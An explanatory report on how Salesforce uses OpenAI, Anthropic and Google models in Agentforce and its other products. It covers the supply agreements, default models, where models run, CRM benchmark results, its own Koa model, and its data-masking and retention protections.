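# Salesforce's use of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in its AI products

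## What Salesforce agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Salesforce is an American software company, founded in 1999, whose main business is customer relationship management (CRM). A CRM system stores a company's records of its dealings with customers, such as contact details, past orders, deals that sales staff hope to close, and support cases. Salesforce took in about $11.3 billion in the three months to 31 July 2026, according to its quarterly report, which OpenCapital reproduces. Subscriptions and support made up 95% of that.

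Since 2023 Salesforce has been adding generative AI to this software, and much of that AI runs on models from three outside suppliers: OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). These are foundation models, large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A foundation model takes in text, called a prompt, and replies with text. It comes with no knowledge of any particular company's customers, so Salesforce's software has to copy the relevant records into the prompt to get a useful answer. A customer who picks a supplier is therefore also deciding whose model will process its records.

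Salesforce's products use these models mainly in prompt templates and agents. A prompt template is an instruction that a company writes once, in a tool called Prompt Builder, with blanks that the software fills from the CRM record. It might be used to draft a reply to a complaint. An agent is a program that works through a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Salesforce's platform for building agents is Agentforce, launched in 2024 and renamed Agentforce 360 in October 2025. Inside it, a component called the Atlas Reasoning Engine gives a model the request and a list of permitted actions. The model's output determines the next action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model until the task is finished. If a shopper asks about a late refund, the agent might look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the payment and write to the shopper.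 Whether the agreements below make a supplier's model available for templates, for Atlas or for both matters because a bad answer in a template spoils a draft, while one in Atlas can lead to an action on a live account.

Salesforce already had its own AI when it launched its first generative product in early 2023. Its older Einstein software was producing more than 200 billion predictions a day (Salesforce, 2023). Such predictive models do not write emails or plan tasks, and the general-purpose models that do are extremely expensive to develop. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round (Anthropic, 2026), which is more than Salesforce's annual revenue at its current rate. Buying access from several developers is cheaper and lets Salesforce change suppliers as one model overtakes another.

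### OpenAI

Salesforce announced its first generative product, Einstein GPT, on 7 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It combined Salesforce's private models with OpenAI's. Salesforce said it would draft sales emails, replies for support staff and marketing copy, and would turn old case notes into help articles. The version for software developers generated code with a model from Salesforce's own research division rather than OpenAI's. Customers could connect their data to OpenAI's models without further set-up, or choose their own external model. The latter option has since grown into the "bring your own model" feature.

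Very little of this was on sale that day. Salesforce listed five versions of Einstein GPT as "launching today" but said under availability that the product was in closed pilot. Its representatives would not name the companies in the pilot or say how many there were, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce Announces Einstein GPT*. Morris (2023), in *Salesforce is joining the ChatGPT frenzy*, reported that Salesforce had not given a price or a date. OpenAI had also built a ChatGPT app for Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, but it had a waiting list. Nearly all the later agreements, across all three suppliers, show a similar gap between what was announced and what was available.

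Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said one reason for OpenAI's interest in the deal was that it "allows us to learn more about real-world usage". He did not say what information OpenAI would learn from, and a supplier can study usage without keeping customers' records. But the remark was awkward because customers were about to ask where their data went, and Salesforce's next product addressed that worry.

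That product was AI Cloud, which Salesforce presented in June 2023. Axios' *Salesforce pitches a safer AI for business* describes it as meant to work with any large language model, with customers using different models for different purposes and a "trust layer" of Salesforce software between the models and the data. OpenAI thus went from the named partner to one of several suppliers. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told customers that they could use such models "without their data ever leaving Salesforce", and Axios interpreted his line "data is not our product" as a dig at OpenAI. But at the same launch, other Salesforce executives described masking personal and commercially sensitive data sent to the models, which means that some data does leave Salesforce.

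Salesforce's current agreement with OpenAI dates from 14 October 2025. Salesforce (2025) said that customers could build agents and prompts with OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-5, and that OpenAI would be a "preferred model" on the Agentforce 360 platform. It did not fully define that phrase, but said customers could select OpenAI as their default for both Atlas and Prompt Builder. This option is modest, since it gives OpenAI no exclusivity and does not necessarily make OpenAI the default for customers who select nothing.

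Of the three agreements Salesforce announced that week, this was the most definite about delivery. OpenAI's models were available in Agentforce the same day, as were ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex in Slack. Salesforce deferred other parts, chiefly the use of its applications and shopping tools inside ChatGPT, and promised more details "in the coming months". It also said it "will bring" voice and multimodal capabilities (those that handle images and sound as well as text) to the platform. The announcement closes with Salesforce's usual warning that unreleased features may arrive late or never, and that customers should base their purchases on what is already available.

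The warning applies more strongly to Salesforce's September 2026 plan for government customers. Missionforce is Salesforce's business unit for government and national security work. In a release that WebWire distributed on 17 September, Salesforce said, without giving a date, that OpenAI's models "will integrate" with its public-sector software on Government Cloud, the separate version of its service for agencies. The models would connect through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several makers.

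The most concrete part of the plan is a tool called the Missionforce Policy Engine. An agency gives it an approved policy document, and an OpenAI model drafts the policy as fixed rules in code, with test cases to check them. A person must approve the result before anyone uses it. Salesforce's example is a state Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) that rechecks a child's eligibility when the family's income changes. The model writes the rules once, and the rules then decide each case. This makes decisions repeatable and open to audit, but it moves the risk to the drafting stage. If the model misread a clause, the error would affect every family the clause covers until a reviewer caught it.

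### Anthropic

Salesforce invested in Anthropic before it became a large customer. Its investment arm, Salesforce Ventures, backed the company in early 2023, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026), an article by Navirum, a consultancy that installs Salesforce software for financial firms. At about that time, Salesforce launched Einstein GPT, its first generative AI product, with models from OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. At the launch, it also announced a $250 million fund for generative AI start-ups.

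Salesforce and Anthropic announced their main supply agreement on 14 October 2025, the same day as OpenAI's. Salesforce (2025) called Claude a "preferred" model too, in this case for regulated industries, naming financial services, healthcare, cybersecurity and life sciences. Anthropic's own statement called Claude "a preferred model". Salesforce announced both preferred suppliers on the same day, so the word cannot mean that it ranked one above the other. OpenAI's label went with a general default that any customer might choose, while Anthropic's was aimed at firms whose regulators care where records are sent. The selling point for those firms was that Claude ran inside computing systems that Salesforce controls, which no other outside model maker could then offer.

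Salesforce and Anthropic said they would start with finance. They planned to connect Claude for Financial Services, Anthropic's version of Claude for banks, insurers and investment firms, to Salesforce's product for the sector, so that agents could better handle financial instruments, insurance claims and the industry's rules. In their example, a financial adviser asks an agent to summarise clients' portfolios, point out new requirements that affect retirement plans, and keep track of which clients have given consent. Both companies listed the industry work as under development, with details to follow.

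They named two companies already using Claude in Agentforce: CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, and RBC Wealth Management, part of Royal Bank of Canada. Neither announcement describes how CrowdStrike used the model. Rohit Gupta, RBC Wealth Management's head of digital adviser platforms, said that Claude and Agentforce helped advisers prepare for client meetings and had saved them "significant time". RBC's American wealth business had also appeared in the Einstein GPT announcement two and a half years earlier, when its head of technology said he was excited to explore generative AI with Salesforce. The 2025 statement is stronger evidence because it reports actual use, but it is still a customer's testimonial in a press release and gives no figure for the time saved.

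Salesforce began its 14 October announcement by saying that regulated industries "can now use" Claude in Agentforce, but near the end it limited access to "select customers". A bank outside that group could not yet buy it. OpenAI's models had no such restriction that day, so Claude was harder to get, even though Salesforce recommended it for the most cautious buyers.

Salesforce also said it was deploying Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across its whole engineering organisation to write and repair its own software. Its engineers would also use it to read specifications and write documentation in Slack. Anthropic was in turn a Salesforce customer. Its staff worked in Slack, and its sales team used Agentforce Sales.

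Any balance between the two preferred suppliers lasted less than a year. In August 2026 Salesforce and Anthropic announced a broader partnership called Claudeforce. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products*, reported that Claude was now the model behind the Atlas Reasoning Engine and the default in Slack, and that the Agentforce parts were already live. OpenAI remained a supplier, with its government plan following three weeks later. But as the default, Claude reaches customers who never change their settings, while in October 2025 Salesforce had offered OpenAI's models only as an option customers could select.

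### Google

Google's agreement came on 16 October 2025, two days after the other two, and did not use the word "preferred". Google Cloud's *Salesforce and Google Expand Strategic Partnership with Deeper Integrations* (2025) says customers can "now" use Gemini to power Atlas, "the brain behind Agentforce". Salesforce Ben, a trade publication for people who work with Salesforce software, also listed Gemini as joining the OpenAI and Anthropic models available for Atlas. The companies also announced versions of Gemini further trained to carry out business processes, and said these beat leading models on "key CRM benchmarks". They did not name the benchmarks or the models they compared against, so buyers cannot check the claim.

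Six months later, on 22 April 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced a further expansion at Google's cloud conference in Las Vegas. On 19 May it revised the text to add Gemini 3.5 Flash, then Google's newest model. According to the revised version, Agentforce would support that model "natively" through Atlas from June. The list of release dates still gives May for "Gemini-Powered Reasoning for Agentforce". If Gemini had been powering Atlas since October, it is hard to see why this feature needed a release date the following May.

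There are innocent explanations. The October feature may have been a limited release, or it may have connected to Gemini less directly than the "native" support of 2026. Salesforce's one usage figure is consistent with either explanation. It said that more than 1,400 customers were already having success with Gemini in Agentforce "to build prompts", which is the template use, where a person asks for a piece of text. Salesforce gave no number for customers whose agents reasoned with Gemini, and the chief technology officer of Bionic, a customer it quoted, spoke of Gemini in the future tense. The figure is good evidence that companies use Gemini inside Salesforce, but it doesn't show whether they used it to control agents.

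It is harder to establish whether support for Gemini 3.5 Flash arrived on time in June. Salesforce's web pages about the Google partnership say that the ability to use Gemini for Atlas "is available now", but that sentence doesn't name a version of Gemini. Just after it, Salesforce describes a contact-centre product as still scheduled for the first half of 2026. The wording therefore probably dates from before the end of June and may well be older than the 3.5 Flash support, so it doesn't establish that the June launch happened. A company that wants Gemini to run its agents should check that the exact model appears in its own Agentforce settings before it signs anything.

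### The money between Salesforce and Anthropic

Model makers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, for both the text a model receives and the text it produces. Stan reported in August 2026 that Salesforce expected to spend around $300 million on Anthropic's tokens that year. Some of this presumably pays for Salesforce's own engineers to use Claude Code, so the sum doesn't measure how much customers use Claude. She also put the value of Salesforce's stake in Anthropic at about $5 billion.

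Salesforce's accounts support the second figure. In the quarterly report that OpenCapital reproduces, Salesforce said that Anthropic made up about 45% of its $11.3 billion strategic investment portfolio on 31 July 2026, or about $5.1 billion. Six months earlier, Anthropic had been 22% of a $7.6 billion portfolio, or roughly $1.7 billion. Salesforce attributed $3.0 billion of the increase to a higher valuation of Anthropic. The most likely explanation for the remaining $400 million or so is that Salesforce bought more shares.

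In the May-to-July quarter alone, Salesforce booked a non-cash gain of $2.7 billion before tax on its Anthropic shares. Its net income that quarter was $3.5 billion. While Anthropic was private, Salesforce carried the shares at cost and revalued them only when investors traded similar shares at a visible price, as they did in the May funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

That method no longer applies because Anthropic has gone public. It closed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported that the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 45% above the May figure, though part of any such rise is new investors' money rather than a gain to existing shareholders. Under its accounting policy, Salesforce values publicly traded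 shares at their market price and records the changes in its income statement. If it keeps the stake, its reported profit will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, starting with the quarter ending in January 2027.

Salesforce has no comparable holding in OpenAI or Google. On 31 July its strategic investments included no publicly traded shares, and so none in Google's parent company, Alphabet. No private holding other than Anthropic exceeded a tenth of the portfolio, so any stake in OpenAI was no larger than that.

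Salesforce's stake is a small share of Anthropic, which limits how much it might influence Salesforce's choice of supplier. At May's valuation, $5.1 billion is about half of one percent of Anthropic, and Salesforce accounts for the stake using a method it reserves for companies over which it has no significant influence. The stake also gives Salesforce no financial reason to overspend on Claude. If Salesforce spent an extra $300 million on Claude purely to lift the value of its Anthropic shares, Anthropic's market value would have to rise by nearly $60 billion for Salesforce to get its money back.

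Salesforce's stake in Anthropic works better as a tie-breaker. Salesforce has to buy tokens anyway, so if two models cost about the same and do the job about equally well, choosing Claude adds no cost and helps an asset that now affects its quarterly results. Salesforce also has an incentive unrelated to the stake. *Salesforce大涨！“软件末日”终结？*, a report by 杨 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites Mike Spencer, a Salesforce finance executive, as saying that both companies earn usage fees when customers reach Salesforce data from inside Claude, and that the link could move customers to more expensive subscriptions.

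None of this proves that Salesforce made Claude the default for financial reasons. Salesforce already owned part of Anthropic when it gave OpenAI preferred status and added Gemini two days later, which suggests it was not trying to shut out Anthropic's rivals. Claude may have become the default because it performed best. But Salesforce had reasons to choose Claude that its customers do not share, so the default is little evidence that Claude is the right model for a particular customer's needs.

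## Choosing a model and where it runs

### The default

Claude is the default in fewer places than Stan's report on Claudeforce suggested. In its announcement on 26 August 2026, Salesforce (2026) called Claude only "a reasoning model" for Atlas and used "default" only for particular products. The main ones are Slack, Agentforce Vibes (a coding assistant) and Agentforce Coworker, which searches a company's data and writes answers. For Agent Builder, where companies make their own agents, it described Claude only as "available".

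A month later, Salesforce's developer documentation gave a different default for those custom agents. As of 22 September 2026, *Supported Models* described the standard setting for Agentforce as a managed mix of models "currently including GPT-4o", an OpenAI model from 2024. Salesforce does not list the other models in the mix, so Claude may be one of them. The alternative setting, "AWS-Hosted", uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock. An administrator can switch between the two settings in Agentforce's setup pages.

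That page may be out of date. It lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind the AWS-hosted setting, but a table on the same page shows that Salesforce now sends Sonnet 4 requests to a newer version. The GPT-4o line could be just as old, since the page also lists OpenAI models up to GPT-5.6. Later documents don't make clear whether these entries are current. Salesforce's *Geo-Aware Routing for Agentforce Coworker*, in its 24 November version, says that Coworker runs on two Claude models, but this doesn't show which models other agents use. On 2 December Salesforce (2026) announced ChatGPTforce, which brings Salesforce's tools into ChatGPT. Sam Altman said OpenAI was excited to bring its models to "more Salesforce products", without naming them.

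A company that never changes its settings probably uses Claude in Slack, Coworker and Vibes, while its own agents use a mix of models that Salesforce chooses. If the company needs to know whose model handles its records, it should select a model by name.

It can do that for a single agent, or for a subagent, the part of an agent that handles one kind of request. Developers make these choices in Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents. In the example in Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script*, a company keeps the Salesforce default for the organisation as a whole, sets one agent to Claude Haiku 4.5 and sets that agent's reservations subagent to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reservations then go to Gemini, the rest of that agent's work goes to Claude, and every other agent stays on the default. (In September Salesforce still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a beta, and it recommends beta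 models only for test and development environments.)

One conversation can therefore pass through models from several makers. Some ready-made agents also use EinsteinHyperClassifier, a Salesforce model that routes requests to subagents. An agent's custom actions may call another model through a prompt template. In Vibes, users can switch models mid-conversation, according to Salesforce's *Model Selection*. A company that wants only one supplier to see its data has to check all of these, because the organisation-wide setting does not control them.

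### Where the model runs

The choice of model also determines whose computers process the request. Some models run inside the Salesforce trust boundary, the environment that Salesforce controls. Others run in what Salesforce calls a shared trust zone, where a partner operates the model under an agreement with Salesforce. A customer can also use its own account with a supplier.

| | Salesforce trust boundary | Shared trust zone | Customer's own account |
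|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude, Amazon Nova | GPT, Gemini | Models from four supported services, or any other through the Open Connector |
| Who runs the model | Salesforce, on Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI, Microsoft or Google | The supplier, or a host the customer chooses |
| Who holds the supply contract | Salesforce | Salesforce | The customer |
| Where the request goes | It stays in Salesforce's part of Amazon's cloud | From Salesforce to the partner | From Salesforce to the customer's account |
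| What speaks for it | Fewer outside companies handle the data | A wide choice of models with no separate contract | The customer's own prices, terms and models |

Salesforce also sells Agentforce 360 for AWS, a version of its platform built around the trust boundary. According to Techzine's *Salesforce brings Agentforce 360 for AWS to AWS Marketplace*, this version keeps model traffic within Salesforce's private AWS cloud, and customers can buy it through Amazon with money they have already committed to spend there.

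Running on Amazon Bedrock doesn't guarantee that a model is inside Salesforce's trust boundary. Salesforce lists two Nvidia models on Bedrock without the trust-boundary label it gives to Claude and Nova. A company that uses Claude through its own Bedrock account is also relying on its own arrangement with Amazon, not Salesforce's. Salesforce plans to offer OpenAI models to government customers through Bedrock, but it's unclear whether they will be inside the boundary, since no OpenAI model on its September list ran on Bedrock.

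The shared trust zone mainly offers a wider choice of models. The September list had sixteen OpenAI text models and eight current Gemini models, compared with eight versions of Claude. It included Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the support Salesforce had promised for June was in place by September at the latest.

None of these routes determines which country a model runs in. Salesforce normally sends a request to a data centre near the customer's instance of Data 360, the service that brings the customer's data together. But if a model has no local deployment, or the local one is down or full, the request can go to the United States. Salesforce lists seven countries where the Claude models behind Coworker have no local deployment: Brazil, Canada, India, Israel, Korea, Singapore and Switzerland.

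Claude runs inside the Salesforce trust boundary, but requests from a Swiss bank that uses Coworker, for example, can still leave Switzerland. If the bank turns on the "Enable In-Region Model Requests Only" setting, its requests to the Claude models Coworker uses fail, so it has to accept processing abroad or do without Coworker's answers. The setting is more useful in a country with a local deployment, though customers will see errors whenever local capacity runs out.

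Even that control was incomplete for Vibes in August 2026. According to Salesforce's *Geo-Aware Model Routing for Agentforce Vibes*, the switch that stops requests from falling back to the United States did not yet work for Claude, the product's default, or for Gemini. Salesforce's general promises about data residency also need checking against the specific model. *You Have Many AI Choices*, a Salesforce article from the GPT-4 era, advertised data residency in India and Brazil for the company's managed models, but those are two of the seven countries without local Claude models for Coworker.

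### Bringing your own model

A company can use Salesforce's "bring your own model" feature (BYOLLM) to connect a model it has trained for its own work, or one from a supplier with which it already has good terms.

The company first needs an account with OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI or Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's own service isn't one of these, so a company that wants Claude this way would most likely go through Bedrock. An administrator then adds the model in a setup tool called AI Models and enters the company's credentials. Salesforce saves the model to a model library, according to Salesforce's *Get Started with Models and Prompts*, and the administrator can configure and test it there before using it.

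From then on, prompt templates and programs can call the model by name like any other. Each request goes to the Models API, the Salesforce interface that passes prompts to models, and through the Trust Layer. Salesforce then forwards it to the supplier using the company's credentials, and the supplier runs the model and sends back an answer. Requests to a model the company brings therefore still pass through Salesforce, and the company relies on both Salesforce's terms and the supplier's.

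Agents can use a company's own model in their custom actions, but this is a narrower role than running Atlas. If a refund is late, for example, the company's model might write the letter to the shopper while a model from Salesforce's list decides whether to issue the payment.

For models outside the four services, Salesforce offers the LLM Open Connector, a published specification for how a model's server should accept requests and return answers. It is modelled closely on OpenAI's interface. Any model whose server follows the specification can connect, including IBM's Granite or one that a company built itself, but someone other than Salesforce has to build the connection and keep the server running.

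A company's bill also changes if it uses its own model. Salesforce meters generative AI in units called Einstein Requests and says customers consume 30% fewer of them with their own model. Work that uses 1,000 Einstein Requests on a managed model would use 700, but the company must also pay the model's supplier. It saves money only if the supplier charges less for that work than the price of the 300 Einstein Requests saved. A company with a large supplier discount might easily save money, but one that sends long prompts to an expensive model could well pay more than before.

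### How well the models do CRM work

Salesforce's own researchers ran all the tests below. The earliest that still matters is *CRMArena-Pro*, from May 2025. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) set up two Salesforce test environments, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers, and filled them with invented records. They wrote 4,280 queries and tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none from Anthropic. Most queries were office tasks, such as sending a support case to the right team or finding an error in a price quote. In the single-turn version, the agent received everything it needed in one message. In the multi-turn version, another model played a user who gave out the details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for them.

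Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 58% on single-turn tasks for the consumer company and 35% on multi-turn tasks for the business company. GPT-4o, the only model Salesforce names in its default mix, scored under 30% on single-turn tasks and under 20% on multi-turn tasks. These scores don't measure Agentforce itself, which adds its own instructions and controls, but they give a company good reason to find out whether its agents run on GPT-4o.

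Another 480 of the queries asked for information the agent should have refused to give, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished prices. With ordinary instructions, every model refused less than 3% of the time. When the models were explicitly told to refuse such requests, GPT-4o's refusals in the single-turn version rose from zero to 34% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reached 24%, but Gemini's success on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. GPT-4o mini, which refused most often, still answered more than a third of the improper requests. Newer models may do better, but it is safer to restrict which records an agent can read, because that protection does not depend on the model refusing.

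*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers models that customers are more likely to choose today. It tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in October 2026, using simulated business systems rather than Agentforce. An agent passed only if it met every condition for the task, which could include taking the right actions in the right order and leaving other people's records alone. In one run, the agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice and then sent a good reply. Only the customer's loyalty points, 310 instead of 155, revealed the mistake. For four systems that the researchers examined closely, grading only the replies would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points.

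Over three rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 83.3%. Neither was on Salesforce's September list of managed models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was on the list, came third in the first round, slightly ahead of the newer Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Sonnet 5 at 81.3%, and the top eight systems were within three points of each other. These scores can't be compared with CRMArena-Pro scores to measure progress, because the tasks were different.

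The models differed far more in cost. At list prices, the full set of tasks cost about $16 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and $191 on Claude Opus 5, or roughly 3 cents and 34 cents per task. A customer that uses its own account would pay that difference directly. Google's model performed better and cost much less, which suggests that Salesforce's stake in Anthropic did not bias the test.

The type of work mattered more than the choice among the leading models. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average of 56% and no model above 68%. Agents also struggled with tasks that included a prohibition. Banerjee and colleagues found that agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91% of these trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 67%, compared with 82% for tasks without a prohibition. Most of these failures occurred because the agent left out a permitted step or got one wrong. A company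 that builds a support agent with strict rules should therefore test both whether the agent obeys the rules and whether it finishes the permitted work.

### Koa, Salesforce's own model

Salesforce's results for Koa warrant more caution because the company is testing a product it sells. Koa is a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a model that others may download and modify, and Salesforce trained it further on simulated CRM work. In *Salesforce Koa*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe software that turned written definitions of agents into practice conversations, with a helper model playing the customer. Koa's reward depended on how many of the customer's questions it resolved, and was zero if it made the same tool call twice in a row.

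Salesforce launched Koa on 15 September 2026, claiming that it matched or beat several leading general-purpose models on CRM tasks "with three times fewer errors" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*). The figure comes from CRM Bench, Salesforce's own test (Nordqvist, 2026, *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia’s Nemotron*).

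The technical paper that followed in October does not support the claim. Chen and colleagues reported CRM Bench scores of 0.87 out of 1 for Koa, 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.90 for GPT-5.5. If everything short of a perfect score counts as error, Koa's error was about a third lower than GPT-4.1's but higher than GPT-5.5's. Salesforce may have used other models or another version of the benchmark for the launch figure.

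Koa's results on the paper's other tests look respectable. It passed 87% of 97 multi-turn tasks, up from 79% for Nemotron before the extra training. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both passed 91%, only about four more tasks than Koa. Koa scored highest on a set of human-checked tool calls, getting 85% fully right against 79% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 led by 90% to 85% on a synthetic set. None of these comparisons includes Claude, the model that most customers who want to stay inside the trust boundary would compare with Koa.

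Koa's clearest advantage is that requests involve no outside model maker, because Salesforce controls the model and runs it within that boundary. Nordqvist reported that pilot customers had it in September and that Salesforce planned to make it generally available in its US regions in winter 2026. Administrators will be able to select it for the whole organisation or for individual agents.

### When Salesforce replaces a model

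A customer that has chosen and tested a model cannot keep it indefinitely, because makers retire old models, usually with a shutdown date. Salesforce announces these retirements in its monthly release notes and, after the shutdown date, redirects requests for the old model to a replacement. Requests for Claude Sonnet 4 now go to Sonnet 4.6, those for GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and those for Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

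This keeps agents and templates running, but it can hide the change, because a program that requests Claude Sonnet 4 by name may get responses from Sonnet 4.6. Every replacement on Salesforce's list comes from the same maker as the original, so the switch does not send a customer's data to a different model company. But the new model may respond differently to a carefully tested prompt, and it may not be available in the same regions. Salesforce advises customers to start switching as soon as it announces a retirement and to test each part of their application with the replacement.

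Customers on the default mix may get less warning, because Salesforce can change the mix even when no model is being retired. They can protect themselves by testing their agents every month on a fixed set of real cases, such as refunds the agent should refuse.

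## Checking which protections cover a request

Salesforce sends a customer's request through its Trust Layer whichever model the customer chooses. Tableau, Salesforce's data-analysis subsidiary, defines the Trust Layer as "a set of agreements, security technology, and data and privacy controls". Customers can observe and test some of the software, but the agreements depend on suppliers keeping their promises, which customers mostly can't see them do.

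### From the record to the answer

Suppose a support worker uses a prompt template to write to a customer, Dana Reyes, about a late refund. Salesforce described the path such a request takes in a 2023 article for developers.

The software first fills the template's blanks from the CRM record and adds related data, such as recent orders. It retrieves only what the person running the prompt has permission to see. If that person can't open payment histories, the software won't send any to the model. How well this works depends on how carefully the company sets those permissions.

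In the next step, masking, the software looks for personal details and replaces each one with a placeholder, so "Write to Dana Reyes about her late $80 refund" becomes "Write to Person_0 about her late $80 refund". Salesforce temporarily stores the link between the name and the placeholder. The model drafts a letter to Person_0, and the software restores the real name before the worker reads it.

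Masking finds these details in two ways. Pattern-based masking looks for text with a recognisable form, such as a social security number, and uses machine learning to find names. Field-based masking relies on labels the company has given to sensitive fields in its CRM. According to Salesforce's *Configure LLM Data Masking Policies*, the default settings cover names, email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and US social security numbers.

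Masking leaves the rest of the prompt readable. That hardly matters for an $80 refund, but in a message about an illness, the unmasked text may be the most sensitive part. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* lists ten types of data that pattern-based masking can cover, and a diagnosis isn't one of them.

Salesforce then adds instructions to the prompt, for example to discourage the model from inventing an answer. The model may not follow them, as the low refusal rates in CRMArena-Pro showed. The software encrypts the finished prompt and sends it to the model.

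When the answer comes back, Salesforce scores it for toxicity, including hate, violence and profanity. It passes the score to the program that requested the answer and stores a copy. Salesforce described no automatic block in its 2023 account, so a company that wants to stop low-scoring answers would need to check whether its own application blocks them.

Finally, the software writes the exchange to an audit log in Data 360. The log includes the original prompt, the masked version, the model's answer and what the user did with it, so a company can use it to check that masking worked. Salesforce therefore still holds this data, because "zero data retention" applies to the model's supplier and not to Salesforce. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) reports that customers decide how long to keep the data and that Salesforce keeps it for 30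 days for compliance. A company that has to delete someone's personal data on request should check the log as well as the CRM record.

Masking can miss sensitive data, and it can also hide data the model needs. Salesforce warns developers that no detection model is 100% accurate and that data from several countries can make some patterns harder to detect. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* gives the example of a ten-digit order number that the software mistakes for a US phone number, so the model has to summarise an order it can't identify.

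When masking is on, Salesforce also limits every model to 65,536 tokens, or very roughly 50,000 English words, even if the model could handle more. The instructions, the records and the answer all have to fit within that limit. If a case history takes up 60,000 tokens and the instructions 2,000, only 3,536 are left for the answer. A company with longer material has to split it up or turn masking off, although the longest prompts are also likely to contain the most personal details.

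### Agents work without masking

Salesforce has turned masking off for Agentforce agents. According to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, masking slowed agents down and interfered with how they planned and carried out actions, and many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent asked to find accounts similar to a particular one needs the details that masking would hide. The article is undated, but Salesforce wrote it before Claude was available in Agentforce and said it had made the decision "last year", so the decision probably dates from 2024, the year Agentforce launched.

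Masking still applies to built-in features such as Service Replies, which drafts answers for support staff. It also applies to prompt templates that people run in Prompt Builder or that companies run through Flow, Salesforce's automation tool. Salesforce's rule of thumb is that masking works as before for interactions outside Agentforce. By that rule, the software would mask data in a template when a support worker runs it but not when an Agentforce agent does. A company can check by running the template both ways with an invented name and comparing the audit logs.

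Instead of masking, Salesforce relies on its suppliers' promises not to retain data, and on the limits each customer sets on what an agent can do and which records it can read. It also offers Claude inside its own trust boundary. The suppliers' promises help a company that doesn't want a model maker to keep its data or train on it, but not one whose rules forbid any outside model maker from seeing personal details. Such a company should not leave its agents on the default setting, which may send those details to an OpenAI model.

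Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Security, Privacy and Architecture* (2026) prohibits customers from submitting payment card numbers to Agentforce. A company can tell its staff not to, but a shopper may still type one into a chat. Masking would catch the number, but the Trust Layer won't apply it before the agent's model reads the chat.

Salesforce tells customers in *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, a training unit, that masking is "currently disabled for agents". Some published accounts miss this exception. Härtfelder (2026), writing for the German technology site heise, described the Trust Layer as replacing personal information with placeholders when an agent processes a request. PromptArmor, a security company, recommends masking as a defence for agents without mentioning that it is off for them.

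### Who promises not to keep the data

Under zero data retention, the company that runs the model promises Salesforce that it won't keep prompts or answers, or train on them, and Salesforce passes that assurance on to its customers. According to Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025), that company is OpenAI when Salesforce sends data to OpenAI directly, Microsoft when GPT runs on Azure, and Amazon when Claude runs on Bedrock. Each is a "sub-processor", a contractor that handles personal data on Salesforce's behalf.

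Salesforce is less careful in its marketing. *Debunking Myths* calls it a myth that Salesforce shares customers' data with outside AI providers, and says the company "will never share customer data" with external parties. That is compatible with sending data to OpenAI only if "share" excludes passing it to a contractor.

Under Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026), suppliers scan prompts and answers with automated classifiers for breaches of their usage policies, but have agreed "to not otherwise retain or use" the data. It isn't clear what "otherwise" allows a supplier to keep when a classifier flags a prompt. In 2023 Salesforce made a more definite claim about OpenAI, saying that OpenAI kept neither the prompt nor the answer once it had processed the request. The notice also covers Claude on Amazon's service, so running inside the trust boundary doesn't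 exempt a request from scanning.

Customers have no direct way to check that a supplier has kept nothing. They can look for masked names in their own audit log, but they can't search OpenAI's servers for a prompt. Salesforce says it has written agreements with its sub-processors and that their compliance is subject to regular audits. Customers can ask for its SOC 2 reports, in which an independent assessor examines Salesforce's security controls. Those reports are useful evidence about Salesforce, but a customer that wants similar evidence about OpenAI or Microsoft should ask for their reports too. Academic work has not provided a direct check either. Shrivastava and Gupta based their comparison of Salesforce and Microsoft on the companies' own documents and left experiments for later.

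### The New York Times order

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, along with data from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. A court overrode that practice on 13 May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other news publishers, when it ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI's objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), quotes the order.

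According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers using OpenAI's zero-retention service. OpenAI said it never stored those API customers' prompts or answers, so it had none to preserve.

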